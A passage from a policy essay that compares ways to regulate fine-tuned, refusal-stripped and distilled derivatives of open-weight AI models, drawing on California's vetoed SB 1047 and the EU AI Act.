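- A start-up trains a small open model on the large model's answers to make a cheap coding assistant. The small model also picks up much of the large one's skill at attacking software.

None of them comes anywhere near a third of the original computation.

### What California tried in 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt with derivatives directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

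The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. California's compute threshold for fine-tuning was fixed until regulators updated it, while the EU's is a third of the compute used to train the original model. The two are close for the smallest model California covered, where the EU's threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

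Below the bill's threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for derivatives. It had to take reasonable care to stop its model and any derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training began, it had to write down how it would test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and how the tests allowed for later modifications, which under the bill included removing safeguards. The developer could not release the model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. It also could not use its licence to pass this liability to the people who downloaded the weights, because the bill voided such terms.

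Legislators arrived at this division of responsibility gradually. Under the May version of the bill, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over any liability (Brookings). By June, the bill included the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold but no cost condition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later described the $10 million condition as a response to the open-source community's concerns (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

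The final text appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $34 million. Read literally, the definition covers fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $34 million and leaves out cheaper ones, including the hospital's and probably the hobbyist's. The July version, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) describes it, covered copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, without the cost condition. Legislators probably copied that condition into the wrong place.

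The mistake would have had odd results. If the hobbyist removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, without any new data, the bill would have counted the result as a derivative, because a separate clause covered changes other than fine-tuning. The developer would still have had to describe how its tests dealt with cheap fine-tuning, since that duty covered every kind of modification. Even without the mistake, the bill would not have covered the start-up's model, because it isn't a copy of the large model and is far too small to be a covered model itself.

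### The objections to SB 1047

Most of the open-source objections concerned developers' responsibility for what strangers do with their models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that developers can't predict every use of their models and would respond defensively. In a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), an industry coalition complained that developers might be liable for downstream uses they couldn't control.

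Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) gave the most useful version of this argument in a letter about an early August draft. They compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They doubted that a developer could name tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, especially for derivatives, and asked lawmakers to divide responsibility according to technical feasibility and the effect on users.

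The final bill addressed some of these complaints. It replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law, and required a shutdown capability only for models and derivatives that the developer controlled. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. According to Brookings, the state attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The civil penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the training computation.

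Supporters of the bill thought developers should be held responsible for some misuse by others. Bengio (2024), a leading AI researcher who backed it, pointed to an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, although the developer's terms forbade it. A careful developer could have tested for that misuse before release.

Newsom (2024) objected for different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He did not mention derivatives, but his objection applies well to the start-up's model. The open-source groups wanted developers to be responsible for less of what happens downstream, while Newsom's argument implies that someone should examine small models too. An arrangement that satisfies both has to identify the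 dangerous small models without making everyone else prove that theirs are harmless.

### Testing the original for foreseeable changes

The first arrangement is close to current EU law for original models in the systemic-risk class. People who make small changes have no model duties, and the original provider must account for those changes in its own assessment. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers consider the range of versions others could make, rather than treat the model as a single product.

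This works better than it may seem for the hobbyist's model, because removing refusals is the most predictable change anyone will make to published weights. If the provider has already tested the model without refusals and found the risk acceptable, the hobbyist has only made that version easier to get. The same test covers the hospital's model, since weakening refusals by accident can't expose more of the model's existing abilities than removing them completely. So the hospital doesn't need to repeat the test, though it should check the quality of its own medical summaries.

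The word-processor comparison is weak here. A developer can't list every crime someone might commit with its model, but it can remove the refusals and measure what the model can do without them. That seems fair to ask under the feasibility principle in the Mozilla letter. It would be less fair to hold the developer responsible for what the model can do after another company trains it on its own rare laboratory data.

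One company bears the cost once, however many derivatives follow, but the start-up's model mostly escapes testing. A provider can foresee that people will train small models on its answers, but it can't know which small model they will choose or how much of the hazardous skill will carry over. It could run a trial distillation into one or two popular small models, which would at least show whether the skill transfers easily.

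A larger gap is that derivatives of an original outside the systemic-risk class have no such assessment to rely on.

### Inheriting the original's status

Under inheritance, any derivative of a systemic-risk model would be a systemic-risk model too, and whoever made it would have the full duties.

But testing every derivative would be expensive and slow. If an evaluator charged $1,000 a day for the Code's suggested 20 working days, the hospital would pay $20,000 to test a model it had adapted for less than $50. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* counted more than 600 derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 on Hugging Face when the bill was being debated. Evaluating 600 models for 20 working days each would take one team about 55 years, and people have since made many thousands more.

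The Code's lighter treatment of "similarly safe" models would help the hospital if its version of the model scored no higher on hazardous tasks and kept the safeguards. But the hospital would need to test its version to find out, and the model's weakened refusals might disqualify it.

Inherited duties would also not apply to hobbyists, because the Act's duties cover only commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's site, cites EU product guidance under which occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. Authorities consider how regularly someone supplies a product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. A hospital that sends other hospitals a new version every month is more likely to count as a commercial supplier than a hobbyist who uploads one file.

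The start-up is in business, but its model descends from a small model that had no systemic-risk status to pass on. A rule could extend that status to any model trained on a systemic-risk model's answers. This would cover the start-up, but also anyone who used a few thousand of those answers to improve a customer-service bot, and it would be hard to prove where a company's training text came from.

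A much lighter form of inheritance would be worthwhile. The rules could require anyone who publishes a derivative in the course of business to name the original model and say whether they changed its safeguards. This would take a few minutes, and the next user would know which earlier tests still apply.

### Measuring what changed

Under the third arrangement, duties would apply when a derivative becomes more dangerous than the model it came from, regardless of computation. This answers Newsom's objection most directly. It has some support from Hacker and Holweg's proposal on jailbreaking and from Tse and colleagues, who tell developers to retest after material changes in training data, post-training methods, architecture or tool use. A regulator could apply the same list to anyone who modifies a model.

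The result depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose a regulator uses a set of hazardous tasks and requires a full assessment whenever a derivative completes at least twice as many of them as the model it started from. The scores might look like this:

| Derivative | Starting model as released | Starting model without refusals | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's language version | 2% | 8% | 4% |
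| Hobbyist's version without safeguards | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Start-up's distilled model | 1% | 3% | 7% |

All three derivatives, including the hospital's, trigger the duty when they are compared with the starting models as released. Only the start-up's does if the starting models' refusals are removed first. This second comparison is better for published weights, because anyone could already get the 8%. It singles out the derivative with a new dangerous skill and leaves refusal removal to the original provider's assessment. But it requires somebody to have tested the original without refusals, and a regulator that sees only the 7% will miss that the small model runs on far cheaper hardware.

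A measured trigger is also circular, because a modifier has to test a model to learn whether the model must be tested. A short, standard screening test would limit the burden, but researchers haven't agreed on one. Casper and colleagues find that results depend on how testers draw out a model's abilities and on small fine-tuning choices, and that no existing toolkit covers the full range of tampering methods. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss accidental damage to safeguards, so the hospital's model might pass a screen even if its refusals are weaker than the hospital thinks.

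A rule covering deliberate changes doesn't need a sensitive test, because a company that trains a model to comply with harmful requests or break into computers knows it is doing so. The rule could require any business that does this to assess that particular danger before distributing the model. Security firms with good reasons for such models would have some extra work, and hobbyists would still be outside the Act.

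### Platforms and commercial deployers

The hobbyist may be anonymous and not covered by the law, but most people will get the model from an identifiable platform that is. Tse and colleagues expect hosting platforms to carry out some of the safety measures for models of intermediate risk. Hugging Face already removes models that violate its content policies but, according to Casper and colleagues, can struggle to identify them reliably.

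Much of the difficulty comes from the number of models. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000 in July 2025. If a basic screen took one hour on a $2-an-hour chip, checking them all would cost about $400,000, which a large platform could afford. If each model needed $1,000 of retraining and expert attention, the bill would be $200 million. A sensible duty would therefore require platforms to run cheap screens widely, then look closely at models that do badly on them, attract many downloads or draw complaints. Small platforms would need a lighter version, or only the largest company could afford to host open models.

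Platforms would also need to know where a model came from. Uploaders can name the base model in a tag, but someone hiding a derivative's origin will leave the tag off. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of technical help for identifying a model's origin.

Developers can watermark the original model before release. Some watermarks are added as the model generates text, and a user can turn them off. Others are built into the weights, either as an unusual behaviour that the developer can test for or as a faint pattern of noise across the parameters. These last longer, though researchers still struggle to make them both hard to notice and hard to remove.

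Heritage inference compares the weights of different models, so it needs no preparation. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values, so researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone and tested whether two models were trained independently. The method could link the hobbyist's upload to the original within minutes of it being posted, and a platform could then check whether the refusals still work.

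In proof of training, a developer uses cryptography to show that it trained a model by a particular process, without revealing the data. The hospital could one day use this to prove that it had added only medical text, but for now a written description would be far more practical.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that people could attribute the actions of a model and its derivatives to those models. Tracing methods would link the start-up's weights to the small model it began with, but not to the large one whose answers it learned from. The large model's developer might recognise that model's phrasing in the small model's output, but this is weaker evidence. Identifying a model's parent also doesn't show who altered it, and none of these techniques works on a file that outsiders can't see.

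A platform that finds a dangerous derivative can delete its copy and warn other platforms, but it can't cancel the permission of people who already have the file. In 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to California's AI Transparency Act, because a draft amendment contained licence-revocation rules. Open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that developers can build on shared work without fearing that someone will withdraw it. The objection is sound, and regulators lose little by accepting it, since someone who uses a model for crime won't stop because the licence has ended. Requiring platforms to stop distributing a particular file would do more good and less damage than revoking licences.

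Commercial deployers are the other visible group. A company that sells access to the hobbyist's version can test it, add filters and watch for abuse, regardless of what the uploader did. The EU's new ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images already works roughly like this, and lawmakers could extend the approach to severe risks such as biological weapons. The start-up would then have to test its coding assistant for cyberattack capabilities before selling it. Hospitals using the Latvian model internally should have much less to do, because they can supervise the staff who use it.

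### Designating individual derivatives

The Commission could also pick out dangerous derivatives one at a time. It would never contact the hospital, and it could consider factors that a formula leaves out, such as a small model's low running costs.

The Commission's existing powers are poorly suited to regulating derivatives below the threshold. Designation puts duties on a model's provider, and someone who changes a model only slightly doesn't normally count as a provider. The Commission would first have to argue that the change was significant even though it fell far below the one-third threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office assumed in April 2025 that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That assumption was more plausible when open models with their refusals removed were less capable, and the Commission could reasonably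 revisit it.

The AI Office's capacity is a harder limit. If its 36-person evaluation unit did nothing else and two people could finish a case in a month, it would handle 216 derivatives a year. It would usually start a case after publication, when the hobbyist's file had already spread. A new upload with slightly different weights might need a new decision, unless the Commission designated a family of near-identical versions at once.

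Designation would be more useful as a warning to others than as a burden on the modifier. If the Commission publicly designated a derivative as dangerous, platforms would have a clear reason to remove it, and companies would know not to build on it. Platforms could then use heritage inference to help find close copies. The Commission would need a quick way to correct mistakes, because a wrongly listed model could lose most of its users within days.

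### Dividing the work

| Arrangement | Who acts, and at what cost | Hospital's version | Hobbyist's version | Start-up's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original | Original provider; one larger assessment | No extra duty | Covered, if the original is in the class | Mostly escapes |
| Inherit status | Every modifier in business; thousands of assessments | Heavy burden | Escapes | Escapes, unless training on answers counts |
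| Measure the change | Modifiers; a screen, then fuller tests for a few | Light, with the right comparison | Escapes, or adds nothing new | Caught, if the start-up tests honestly |
| Platforms and deployers | Hosts and sellers; cheap to screen, expensive to investigate | Light check | Removed from large sites; private copies remain | Caught when someone hosts or sells it |
| Designation | Commission; staff time for each case | Left alone | Caught late | Caught if somebody reports it |

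Full inheritance is the worst of the five options because it burdens the hospital most and doesn't reach the hobbyist. The other four address different failures and could be combined. The original provider should do the most, because only it can act before the weights are public and one good test of its model without refusals replaces thousands of tests on derivatives.

A business that deliberately removes a model's safeguards or adds a hazardous skill should assess that danger before distributing the modified model, even if the work cost only $50. Platforms should check where popular derivatives came from and act on credible reports, and the Commission should reserve designation for the few derivatives that matter most. Anyone else who modifies a model would only have to name the original and describe what they changed.

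This would still leave the hobbyist free to share the file privately or post it on a site outside the EU's reach, so the most valuable change may be to the rules for original models rather than derivatives. The Commission could designate strong models just below the systemic-risk threshold before release, or lawmakers could require a basic test, with refusals removed, for large general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class. Someone would then at least have measured the original model's capabilities before the hobbyist shared a derivative.
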